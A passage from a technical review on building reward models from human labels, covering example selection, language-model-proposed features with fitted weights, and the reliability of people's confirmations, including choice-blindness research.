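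Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, did make that comparison. Their policy, a small language model called Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, took the place of a human expert and gave each story a detailed critique and a score from 0 to 100. Qwen3-8B also served as the reward model, and its prompt was meant to bring its scores closer to the expert's. The prompt contained either a rubric written from ten of the expert's assessments or five assessments in full. These methods could use only five to ten complete assessments at once, so Ye and Benton tried three ways of picking them from a pool of about 100 stories:

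- **Random selection** took stories from the current policy by chance.
- **Highest variance** had the reward model score each story ten times, and took those with the largest standard deviation relative to their mean score.
- **Highest disagreement** took the stories whose advantage differed most between the reward model's scores and the expert's.

They then measured how closely the reward model's advantages correlated with the expert's on other stories. Neither targeted method improved on random selection, either at the start or after 350 training steps, when the policy was writing different stories. Agreement with the expert differed more between two prompts written from the same examples than it did, on average, between selection methods.

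This is evidence against a large benefit, but a small one could have been lost in the variation between prompts. The targeted methods also have weaknesses. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean favours bad stories, because a standard deviation of 5 counts twice as much at a mean score of 30 as at 60. Selecting by disagreement can only make better use of the space in the prompt. It doesn't save the expert any work, because the expert must assess all 100 stories before the system can pick ten.

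Ye and Benton did not test diversity-based sampling, and their result may not apply to a person's idea of respect. Stories by one policy may share so many faults that any ten reveal the same ones. A strong model writing a rubric can also fill gaps from its general knowledge of fiction, but it has no such knowledge of whether a particular person minds an agent walking through an empty orchard.

The null result fits Kwon and colleagues' test of the stubborn negotiating style, in which the explanations mattered more than the choice of examples.

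### Tests with larger sets of labels

Conventional reward models can learn from thousands of labels, so selection has more room to help them. The results are mixed here too.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight selection rules with three language models, two datasets and five repetitions. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each and offered every rule 20,000 possible comparisons, from which it chose between 125 and 1,000. Existing reward models supplied the labels. The best rules came from the statistical theory of experimental design and combined diversity with uncertainty. The basic version chooses the set of comparisons with the largest value of

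determinant of the sum of p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

Here, d is the list of differences between the two answers' features, and p is the current model's probability that the first answer wins. Suppose there are two features, length and politeness, and p is 0.5 for every pair. If the answers in each of two pairs differ only in length, by one unit, the determinant is 0. If one pair differs only in length and the other only in politeness, again by one unit, it is 0.0625. A feature that never varies therefore reduces the score to zero, which is the mathematical form of the orchard problem. The factor p(1 − p) measures uncertainty about which answer will win. It is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0099 when the model gives one answer a 99% chance of winning.

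This rule and a variant that also takes earlier labels into account ranked new answers more accurately than the other six rules, and their results varied less between runs. Both did even better with small batches and frequent retraining. But the features came from a language model's internal representation of each answer, and Shen and colleagues caution that the method needs this representation to be informative. Like k-means in IRDA, it can't select for variety in something the features don't capture.

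*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrary result. It tested active selection with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The active method first picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in reward. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, this method had no statistically significant advantage over choosing pairs at random, although each round took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some failures in Gemma-2B, an older small model. When that model was trained to be harmless, random selection lowered its scores on general benchmarks by about 10 or 12 points on average, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed, while active selection barely changed the scores.

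In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that choosing pairs of answers with large differences in quality worked much better. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote an answer. A reward model estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the system picked one pair for a language model to judge. One of the two new selection rules picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. If answer A has an estimated reward of 2 ± 0.5 and answer B one of 0 ± 1, the plausible gap is 2.5 − (−1) = 3.5. Data selected by the new rules matched or beat datasets built without active selection, with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. The new rules also outperformed a rule based only on uncertainty.

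Both methods favour pairs with a large gap, so their results probably differ because of the pools of answers. Thirty models of different sizes and families write good and bad answers, and a random pair may contain two of similar quality. Oh and colleagues took all their answers from the policy itself, and they suggest that such answers are informative enough for random pairs to work well. If so, selection can help only if the pool contains useful pairs that random draws tend to miss. This explanation doesn't fit every result, since Shen and colleagues also compared answers written by a single model. However, they evaluated only the reward model, and a better reward model may not produce a better policy.

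Selection has also helped at a much larger scale. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) concerns reward models that score each step of a solution. A model trained on 256,000 actively selected examples did significantly better than one trained on the same number of random examples from a pool of over a million.

None of these experiments shows how selection works with human judges, because Shen, Oh, Melikidze and their colleagues all used labels from other models. A reward model produces the same label for a close call every time, but people are least consistent on close calls, so uncertainty-based sampling may work less well with them. Human experts' time is expensive, though, so extra hours of computing are easier to justify than they were for Oh and colleagues.

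### When each method makes sense

The argument for making the first few examples diverse is strong even without a direct test, because labels can't reveal a preference about something that never varies across them. Clustering should use features that a person might care about, such as whether the agent took an apple that wasn't its own. A designer who knows of a rare but serious behaviour should add an example of it by hand, since neither clustering nor a random draw is likely to find one.

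Comments can also guide the search for later examples. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a system that helps a user find a suitable language model by showing pairs of answers from different models. It favours models that seem promising or that it has little information about. If the user writes "I need a cheap model", another language model marks the candidates that fit, and these get a bonus in the next selection. An orchard system could respond to a remark about garbage by looking for trajectories in which the agent walks past some. It would need a different balance between promising and unfamiliar examples, because a reward model must also recognise bad behaviour, while Nguyen and colleagues' system only has to find one favourite.

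Uncertainty-based sampling makes sense once the model has roughly learned the person's standard, provided that its probabilities are reasonably calibrated and the person can decide close cases. Random selection is the better default if the pool consists of similar answers from one policy or if judgments are easy to collect.

Checking the reward model also requires random cases. Accuracy on the hardest cases understates how well the model does overall, and those cases will not include its confident errors. Participants in the orchard study took about 16 seconds to label a trajectory without explaining it, so labeling 20 random ones would take between five and six minutes. If the reward model is wrong about one trajectory in ten, a sample of that size has an 88% chance of including at least one error.

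## Turning labels into candidate features

Once a person has labeled a few trajectories, a language model can look for patterns in the labels and propose properties that might explain them. These untested properties are called candidate features. In the orchard example, "the agent stayed in its own orchard" is a candidate feature if the agents that stayed tended to get the label "respectful". Only proposed features can later receive a weight or a place in a rubric.

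### One query for hypotheses and alternatives

IRDA makes its proposals in a single query. The prompt contains all the judged trajectories and the person's feedback on each. Blair and colleagues ask the model for a hypothesis about which features the person used, and for alternative features the person could consider. They write this step as

(H, A) = G(D)

where D is the set of trajectories with feedback, G is the language model, H is the hypothesis and A is the list of alternatives.

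Suppose a participant calls two trajectories disrespectful because the agent "went into someone else's part". The hypothesis might be that respectful agents stay in their own orchard. Alternative features might be whether the agent takes apples from someone else's orchard, or whether it collects garbage before it picks apples. The study let participants revise their earlier feedback once, and seven of the 21 orchard participants did so after responding to such proposals.

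The labels can be evidence against a hypothesis only if the feature it describes varied in the sample. Otherwise, the model has to rely on its general knowledge of what people call respectful.

The features that participants in the orchard study used were hard to guess from a few labels. One participant looked only at whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Some features, such as the agent's position, could be determined from a single moment. Others, such as whether the agent collected garbage before picking apples, depended on a sequence of steps.

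IRDA has the person test each hypothesis and never checks it statistically against the labels. Other methods do run statistical checks, and most first turn each feature into a number.

### From features to a reward

Let f_k(y) be the score of a trajectory or answer y on feature k, and let w_k be the weight of that feature. The reward is

r(y) = w₁f₁(y) + w₂f₂(y) + … + w_K f_K(y) = Σ w_k f_k(y)

A rubric with fixed weights has the same form. Here, though, the weights come from people's choices. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, chose 13 features in advance, including factuality, readability and excessive length, and had a language model score every answer on each of them. They then put the weighted sum into the Bradley-Terry model:

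P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ w_k [f_k(A) − f_k(B)])

This is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' feature scores. Suppose A scores 2 points higher than B on factuality and 1 point lower on brevity, and the current weights are 0.5 for factuality and 0.4 for brevity. The weighted sum is (0.5 × 2) − (0.4 × 1) = 0.6, so the model predicts a 65% chance that the person will choose A. If the person chooses B, the update lowers the weight of factuality and raises the weight of brevity by half as much, because the answers differ half as much in brevity.

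Go and colleagues first rescaled each feature to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to make the weights comparable. They also added a penalty on large weights (regularization) to keep chance patterns in the data from producing extreme values.

Such a model has few parameters to fit. With answer length as an extra feature, it had 14 weights, while training a conventional reward model adjusts a whole neural network. The researchers fitted two models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. On new answers, the two weighted sums agreed with each other much more than the two conventional models did.

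They also generated 16 answers per prompt, took each model's top-scoring answer, and had Claude compare it with a random one from the same 16. On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the weighted sum's top answer won 74% of the time and the conventional model's won 59%, although both used the same small language model. When GPT-3.5 scored the features instead, the weighted sum's win rate rose to 81%. On a second dataset, the weighted sum won 58% of the time and the conventional model 56%, a difference within the margin of error.

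The fit can give a useless feature a weight close to zero, but it cannot add a feature that is missing from the list of 13.

### Two features that the labels cannot separate

Even when the right feature is among the candidates, the labels may not distinguish it from a wrong one. In an invented example, a person labels six trajectories. The person calls the agent respectful in the three where it stays in its own orchard and picks its own apples, and disrespectful in the three where it enters a neighbour's orchard and takes apples. A language model proposes two features: f₁ is 1 if the agent leaves its orchard, and f₂ is 1 if it takes another agent's apples. Both features have the same value in every trajectory, so each explains all six labels.

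If we read the labels as comparisons, every respectful trajectory is preferred to every disrespectful one. The respectful trajectory is 1 lower on both features, so the predicted probability of that preference is σ(−w₁ − w₂), which depends only on the sum of the weights. A sum of −2 gives 0.88, however it is split between the two weights. Six hundred more trajectories of the same two kinds would not determine the split.

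A seventh trajectory can distinguish the features. In it, the agent leaves its orchard only to collect garbage, so f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0.

| Explanation | w₁ (leaving) | w₂ (taking apples) | Staying beats theft | Staying beats collecting garbage | Collecting garbage beats theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only leaving matters | −2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Only taking apples matters | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
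| Both matter equally | −1 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

If the person calls the seventh agent respectful, leaving is not enough by itself to make an agent disrespectful. If they call it disrespectful, leaving is enough, and comparing this case with one of the thefts would show whether taking apples makes the behavior worse.

Before the seventh label, a fit with a penalty on squared weights would produce the weights in the last row, because their squares add up to 2, compared with 4 in each of the other two rows. A reader might conclude from those weights that the person cares about both things, when the even split came only from the penalty.

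The seventh trajectory also introduces a new property, cleaning up. A person who calls the agent respectful may dislike trespassing but forgive it when the agent cleans up. An eighth trajectory, in which the agent wanders through the neighbour's orchard and does nothing else, would test this. Some combinations of properties may never be available. If an agent has to enter a square to pick its apple, no trajectory can show it taking a neighbour's apples without entering the neighbour's orchard.

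Asking the person which feature decided their choice may be quicker. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* does this in a mushroom-foraging task, where the reward is a weighted sum of colour, shape and weight. It combines choices between whole mushrooms with questions about single features. Someone who says they like a mushroom for its colour and shape also implies that its weight may not matter.

### Testing each proposal against the labels

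Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, extract a short list of principles from a set of comparisons. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model gives feedback according to written principles, known as a constitution. The inverse method starts from the feedback and looks for the principles:

1. For each comparison, a language model proposes several principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
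2. The k-means algorithm groups similar principles, and the system keeps a random one from each group.
3. The language model applies every remaining principle to every comparison. Each principle votes for the first answer or the second, or does not apply.
4. The system discards principles that apply to less than 10% of the comparisons or do not help to reproduce the labels. It ranks the rest by the number of correct votes minus the number of wrong ones.

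This ranking can place a narrow principle above a broad one. On 648 comparisons from AlpacaEval, a dataset of human preferences, a principle that favours numbered lists applied to 12.2% of the pairs and matched the human choice in 73.4% of those, giving about 58 correct votes, 21 wrong ones and a net score of 37. A principle that favours overly long answers applied to 80.4% of the pairs but matched the human choice in only 52.2% of those, giving about 272 correct votes, 249 wrong ones and a net score of 23.

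Testing was the most important part of the procedure. When Findeis and colleagues removed the testing and filtering, agreement with the labels fell on every dataset. Where the labels conflicted with the language model's own preferences, the untested principles agreed with the labels no more often than chance.

GPT-4o already agreed with most of the original AlpacaEval labels, so a constitution could add little. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels, which gave the most informative test of the method. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels. With one derived from 65 comparisons, it matched 66% on new pairs. A short list of sentences can steer a model towards preferences it would otherwise reject, although GPT-4o still got about a third of the cases wrong.

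Leaving and taking apples would each score six out of six, so the votes do not solve the orchard problem. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that a principle can match the labels even if it played no part in the annotators' decisions.

### Proposals with fitted weights

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) combines proposals from a language model with weights fitted to people's choices. 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the participant.

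In each pass, a language model received ten comparisons, each including the question, the memories, both answers and the participant's choice. It proposed ten features that might explain the choices. Five passes produced about 50 proposals, and a further query merged those that described the same thing. In one run, this left 12 features. Three concerned memory, such as whether an answer assumes more about the user than the question establishes, and nine concerned the answer's form and quality.

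The weights then come from the logistic regression above, with a baseline b for the general tendency to choose the answer that uses memory:

p = σ(b + Σ w_k x_k)

loss = −average of [z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2) Σ w_k²

Here x_k is the rescaled difference between the two answers on feature k, and z is 1 if the participant chose the answer that uses memory. The last term is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. The researchers repeated both the proposing and the fitting for each split of the data, and tested only on participants whose labels neither step had used. Otherwise, features that a model proposed because they fit certain labels would look good when tested on those same labels.

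The test used 291 comparisons in which participants had called one answer much better.

| Predictor | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the answer without memory | 55.0% |
| Language model comparing the answers directly | 58.1% |
| Language model with the proposed criteria as a rubric | 59.6% |
| Fitted weights, memory features only | 62.5% |
| Fitted weights, other features only | 67.0% |
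| Fitted weights, all features | 72.8% |

Giving the criteria to a language model raised its accuracy by only 1.5 points, while a model with fitted weights scored 13 points higher still. Some of this advantage may come from exact measurement, since the weighted model could use a count of headings and the ratio of the answers' lengths. These two features had the largest weights, 0.646 and 0.571, compared with 0.386 for how relevant the memories were to the question. The fit therefore revealed a preference for long answers with many headings, which a developer may not want to reward.

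The study describes 72.8% as approaching the participants' own consistency. Ten of them repeated their judgments after three days, and 73.9% of their 46 clear preferences stayed the same. A predictor could still score higher than that. If each judgment independently matched a stable preference 85% of the time, two judgments would agree about 74% of the time, but a perfect predictor of the stable preference would match 85% of the judgments.

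This model is also not quite ready to serve as a reward. The relevance of the memories is a property of the question, scored without looking at either answer. It helps predict whether someone wants an answer that uses memory at all. In training, the policy's answers to one prompt would all have the same value on this feature, so it would cancel out of the advantage. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* leaves training a policy to future work.

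### Describing differences before anyone gives a label

All the methods so far show the model which answer won or rely on a list written in advance. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) instead start by having a language model read two items, such as two cover letters, name the features on which they differ, and note which item is stronger on each. A second query groups these descriptions into a shared set of features.

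A statistical model then estimates how every item scores on every feature. If Δ is the difference between two items' true scores on a feature, the model assumes that

P(the language model mentions the feature) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

P(it names the first item as stronger, if it mentions the feature) = σ(Δ + β)

The function log(2 cosh Δ) is a smooth approximation of |Δ|. The constant γ measures how readily the language model mentions this feature, and β measures its bias towards the item it reads first. With γ = −2 and β = 0, the model would mention the feature in 21% of pairs with equal scores and in 73% of pairs whose scores differ by 3. When it mentioned the feature in the latter pairs, it would name the right item 95% of the time. The absence of a mention is therefore also evidence that the two items are similar in that respect.

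To test the method, Arnaudo and colleagues generated 200 cover letters with 16 properties for it to recover, such as years of experience and knowledge of Python. The method recovered all 16. GPT-5.4, given all the letters in one query and asked for the distinguishing features, recovered 13. The single query cost $0.26, against $3.45 for the method. When the researchers spent $3.42 on scoring GPT-5.4's features more carefully, it still recovered 13, so it had not proposed the other three.

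Filtering also helped. The pairwise descriptions gave 32 features, and the method discarded 11 whose scores it could not estimate reliably. The remaining 21 still covered all 16 properties.

The method did less well on real debates. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The method found 29 features of the replies, such as concrete illustrations and a confrontational tone, and kept 16 as reliable. Those 16 identified the persuasive reply in 62.1% of 800 pairs, compared with 59.3% for reply length alone and 61.3% for features that a language model proposed without reading any debates. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so using the debates may not have improved prediction beyond the model's prior guesses.

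Such guesses probably work better for persuasion, which people have written a lot about, than for one person's idea of respect. For the orchard, pairwise descriptions might be more useful earlier, for finding out how the trajectories differ before choosing which ones the person should judge.

### Plausible but false explanations

With few labels, some features will fit by chance. Suppose a property is unrelated to a person's standard and appears at random in half of the trajectories. It has a 1/16 chance of matching all four of an orchard participant's labels. Among 50 such properties, about three would match perfectly, and a language model that sees the labels is likely to propose those. With ten labels, the expected number of perfect matches falls to 0.05.

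A false hypothesis may also appeal to experts. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play the strategy game Diplomacy and asked how its behaviour changed during training. Another language model read summaries of the games and proposed 14 hypotheses, which three experts rated highly.

The researchers then gave language models one excerpt from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. Only three of the 14 hypotheses significantly improved the answers. Some hypotheses were hard to test this way because each excerpt was only 250 tokens long, and a pattern such as proposing a pact while planning to attack the same player may become visible only over a whole game. Even so, the experts' approval was a poor predictor of whether a hypothesis would improve the answers.

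### Features that a model cannot score consistently

A vague name can make a real feature useless for scoring. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the names. A neural network first finds recurring patterns in how the two answers in a pair differ. GPT-5 then reads five pairs that show a pattern strongly and describes it, for example as "uses emojis". A second language model receives only this description and marks which answer shows the property more in each of 300 other pairs. If its marks do not correlate significantly with the pattern, the researchers discard the feature.

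A simpler version would work for IRDA. The system could score the same trajectories on a proposed feature twice, with different wordings or different models, and compare the results. Arnaudo and colleagues express this kind of reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between items. If the true differences have a variance of 4 and the scoring errors add another 4, the reliability is 0.5. Fitting to such noisy scores tends to shrink the feature's weight, so a feature the person cares about deeply can look unimportant.

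Movva and colleagues also separate measurable preferences (features that vary between the answers in a dataset) from expressed preferences (features that predict people's choices). This distinction shows whether a feature has a low weight because people are indifferent to it or only because it varies too little between the answers. Across seven datasets, their named features captured on average 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over chance.

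Some annotators had written down reasons for their choices, which the method did not use. In 60.4% of those cases, the reason matched at least one of the four features that stood out in the pair. For four random features that did not stand out, the rate was 33.3%, so about half of the agreement could be due to broad descriptions and a lenient judge. Like Findeis and colleagues, the researchers do not claim that their features caused the choices, but they add that a model can learn a feature from the labels either way.

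### Conditional rules

According to Blair and colleagues, most orchard participants combined their features through hierarchical and conditional rules. A weighted sum can express some hierarchies. If theft has a weight of −10 and five minor yes-or-no features have weights of 1 each, the minor features can't outweigh a theft even together. But the penalty on large weights discourages a weight like −10, and a handful of labels provides little evidence for choosing it over −2.

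A rule that reverses the effect of a feature is beyond any weighted sum of separate features. Suppose a person finds it considerate when an agent collects garbage in its own orchard but intrusive when it does so in a neighbour's. The weight for collecting garbage would have to be positive in one place and negative in the other. Adding the product of the two features solves this:

r = w_L L + w_G G + w_LG (L × G)

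Here L is 1 if the agent leaves its orchard, and G is 1 if it collects garbage. With w_G = 1 and w_LG = −2, collecting garbage adds 1 in the orchard and subtracts 1 elsewhere. But the number of products grows quickly. Twelve features form 66 pairs, and few people will supply enough labels to fit 66 more weights.

Oprea and Bâra (2026) report in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that such interactions matter in practice. They added four features to text-based reward models: length, toxicity, refusal, and similarity between prompt and answer. They also added terms that multiply these features by the model's internal representation of the text. A standard measure of ranking quality, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. The features had weak effects on their own, but their interactions influenced the predictions. A person could not read the resulting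 rules, however, because the internal representation is a list of unnamed numbers.

Decision trees are easier to read, since each question can depend on the previous answer. The first question could be whether the agent left its orchard and the next could be about garbage, with a different reward at the end of each branch. In *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*, Kalra and Brown learn reward functions of this form from people's preferences.

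IRDA avoids the problem by keeping the rule in words. "Collecting garbage is fine unless it's in someone else's orchard" can go straight into the prompt. But there are no weights to inspect, and the model may not apply the exception the same way each time.

### Preferences that nobody can put into words

In the study of a self-driving car's dilemmas, one of the nine participants said they had decided several hard cases by "first instinct" or "vibes". A list of proposed reasons helps most with people like this, who may still recognise a reason when someone else names it. A statistical fit can also find patterns that people would not mention. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the number of headings had the largest weight, though probably few participants would have given it as their reason.

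Other preferences may have no convenient name, or may depend on details missing from the language model's input. The one-third of the signal that Movva and colleagues' features missed could include some of these preferences, along with many small effects that would each need a separate feature. A conventional reward model can learn such preferences without named features, but it needs far more labels. IRDA keeps the person's unexplained labels in its prompt, but they may contribute little, since GPT-3 did no better than a small neural network in the Ultimatum Game when it had ten labels and no explanations.

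## What a person's confirmation adds

A feature that a language model proposes can fit every label a person gave and still be unrelated to their reasons. One remedy is to ask the person, as IRDA does after they have judged the first few trajectories. The aim is to correct the model's hypothesis and to help the person work out what they think.

### The confirmation loop

The system sends the person a message with its hypothesis and the alternatives. Blair and colleagues ask the person to say in their own words whether the hypothesis is right and why each feature does or does not matter. If this changes the person's idea of respect, they can explain the first trajectories again, and the system makes new proposals. The loop ends when the person says their view is stable.

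IRDA keeps the person's replies in its scoring prompt, so a feature can affect the score even if no trajectory showed it. The person's reply is then the only evidence for that feature.

Only one of the nine participants in the self-driving study repeated the loop, compared with seven of the 21 in the orchard study. Blair and colleagues allowed only one repetition, to limit the length of dialogues that already averaged 16 and 18 minutes. Those eight people had to stop whether or not they were sure, so the counts can't show how many rounds a person needs to settle on a view. Confirmation may still have helped in the self-driving study despite the low count, because a participant could correct a hypothesis in one reply and see no need to explain the old cases again.

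### Marking the features that mattered

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a way to turn a person's answers about features into numbers. In the full version of its mushroom task, each mushroom has six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell) with three possible values each. The reward is again a weighted sum, in which θ_j is the weight of feature j. The training loss combines the user's choices between whole mushrooms with their answers about which of the two they prefer on each feature:

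loss = (1 − β) × loss on whole mushrooms + β × loss on single features

Both parts are Bradley-Terry losses. The second compares the rewards of the two mushrooms on one feature at a time. Weighting the two parts equally (β = 0.5) worked best.

The user also describes which features decided the choice. The method treats any feature they leave out as irrelevant to that choice, and creates extra training pairs by swapping its values between the two mushrooms. Suppose a user prefers mushroom A for its colour and doesn't mention height. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between A and B in the rewards for colour and height. Swapping the heights gives a second pair with the same label, and the loss on the two pairs is

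−log σ(θ₁d₁ + θ₂d₂) − log σ(θ₁d₁ − θ₂d₂)

The sum stays the same if θ₂ changes sign, and for any given θ₁ it is smallest when θ₂ is 0. So if the user doesn't mention height, the weight of height moves towards zero. If the user names two features and the mushrooms differ in the other four, swapping those four in every possible combination adds 15 pairs to the one the user judged.

If a user doesn't mention height, they may never care about it, or it may only have been irrelevant to the choice between these two mushrooms. The method makes the second, narrower assumption and swaps only values that occur in the pair. This would matter in the orchard, where a participant may not mention theft because neither agent in the pair stole a neighbour's apples. Swapping that feature then changes nothing, so the feature's weight stays undetermined, whereas the broader assumption would push it to zero.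 Both assumptions are wrong when a feature did matter but the person forgot to mention it.

The researchers first simulated a user who always answered correctly, with reward functions that depended on six, three or one of the six features. They measured success by the probability that the learned reward gave to the truly best mushroom. Comparisons alone did worst, feature questions and silence each helped, and the combination needed the fewest examples. The advantage was greatest when few features mattered, which makes sense because silence then rules out the most.

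A second experiment used descriptions that people had written for an earlier study of flight bookings. Each writer had been given a randomly generated reward function to put into words, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 marked which of eight features each description mentioned. Even with these imperfect descriptions, the combined method learned more accurate rewards than comparisons alone.

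Thirty-six people judged mushrooms in three groups of 12, and the rewards learned from their answers showed the same pattern as in the simulation. People who answered a question about every feature took longer and found it harder to describe their preferences than people who only picked mushrooms. Those who also described the deciding features did not differ significantly from the people who only picked. This is odd because they did everything the slower group did and also wrote descriptions. With groups this small, the result is weak evidence that writing descriptions adds no effort.

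The participants also had an easier task in the study than they would in the orchard. The researchers gave them the reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's tastiness, so they could read the relevant features off a chart. People can evidently pass on reasons they have in front of them, but nobody has such a chart for their own idea of respect.

### Reflection or suggestion

In interviews after the orchard study, five participants said that the system's hypotheses and alternatives made them reconsider what respect meant. Two of them used the suggestions to narrow their criteria, and two began to think about respect in new ways. Another participant considered the alternatives and kept their original view. In the self-driving study, one person added new factors when the first ones left two groups of potential victims equal, while another applied the same rules throughout.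 The participant who went by "vibes" did so in only three or four hard cases.

Blair and colleagues interpret the changes as the result of reflection that helped participants construct their preferences. They cite research in which, after reflecting, consumers reported their preferences more accurately and doctors made more accurate diagnoses. But a definition of respect, unlike a diagnosis, has no correct answer against which to measure improvement.

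The changes could also come from suggestion. A participant who has never thought about garbage might read that it could matter, assume the system has a reason for raising it, and agree. The test labels can't rule this out, because Blair and colleagues collected all 50 of them after the dialogue. A preference planted by the system could have influenced both the prompt and the labels, and the reward model would then have got credit for predicting it. The researchers also identified the twelve features of respect from participants' conversations with the system, so the system may have been the first to propose some of them.

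A proposal can change a person's answer just by reminding them of something they care about, so showing that the proposals influenced people would not establish whether their confirmation is reliable. It would be more informative to know whether they would have accepted almost any feature, and whether they still apply the new one days later without the reminder.

### Standards that shift during grading

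People's standards can change even when nobody suggests a new one. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this with EvalGen, a tool for checking language models' answers. GPT-4 proposes criteria, the user edits them and grades some answers as good or bad, and the tool writes checks that match the grades as closely as possible. Nine practitioners tried it on a model that extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets.

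Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two others, for example, first marked an answer as bad if any extracted name was not a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the names were proper nouns.

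The answers prompted these changes, not the proposed criteria, which supports the view that people discover their standards by judging cases. But the two participants had also relaxed a rule to fit what the model was producing. If a person's standard adapts to the policy's usual faults, a reward based on that standard may stop penalising those faults. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on which answers participants happened to see. A person may therefore need to confirm the criteria again once training has changed the policy's behaviour.

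Consistent labels don't prove that a person has settled on a standard. One participant twice graded an answer as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, although they did not think it was bad.

Eight of the study's nine participants were pleasantly surprised that the criteria the model proposed reflected what they wanted, and one said the proposals cured writer's block. Participants still deleted some proposals and added one or two of their own. When they later rated whether the finished checks agreed with their grades, the average was only 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

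People can accept the same sentence and mean different things by it. All participants had a rule against hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore any name that appeared as a hashtag, such as #Nike. Another wanted it to extract "Nike" and drop the symbol. Both received code that searched the model's answer for the # symbol, which was right for the second person but wrong for the first.

Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses its criteria without human input. For product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks, based on human-chosen criteria, caught 73% of the bad answers, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good answers. For summaries of medical conversations, EvalGen used three checks and SPADE five, and both caught 33% of the bad answers. Human choice clearly removed useless criteria, such as one that required a neutral tone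 in the medical summaries. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because the researchers chose the criteria themselves, two of them had graded all the answers, and the two systems selected their checks by different procedures.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

Confirmation assumes that people know why they gave their labels. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* cites a famous 1977 article by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, "Telling more than we can know", which argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices.

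Experiments on choice blindness test this by secretly changing what a person chose. In the first, by Petter Johansson and colleagues in 2005, participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time. Some justified their choice with details that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that these false explanations did not differ significantly from explanations of real choices in certainty, specificity or emotionality.

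Moral opinions seem open to the same trick. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey that secretly reversed some of their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that people are blind to such changes. In the study, 41 people chose between pairs of photographs on a computer, and in eight of 30 trials the researchers then showed them the photograph they had not chosen. Participants reported 56% of these swaps as they happened. After the researchers revealed the manipulation, participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30, and seldom picked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils also widened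 more after a swap than after a correct photograph, even when they did not report the swap at the time.

Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the trials but later identified as many swaps as the others did. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for choices they had not made. These people knew what they had chosen and went along with the researchers anyway. Swaps were easier to notice than in the original study because participants had five seconds to look at each photograph and the researchers used no sleight of hand. The result therefore does not show that participants in the original study noticed as many.

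A person might approve a wrong feature because they misremember their reason or because they go along with the system out of politeness. The cause makes little difference to the reward model, since the wrong feature enters the prompt either way. Asking for an explanation, as IRDA does, offers limited protection, because people can explain choices they never made. Agreeing might even strengthen a mistaken preference. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people liked an option more after choosing it, though accepting a proposed feature may not have the same effect.

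### What a "yes" is worth

How much a confirmation proves depends less on how often people accept correct hypotheses than on how often they accept wrong ones. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is correct before anyone asks, a the share of correct hypotheses that people accept, and b the share of wrong ones they accept. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a "yes":

P(correct, given "yes") = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

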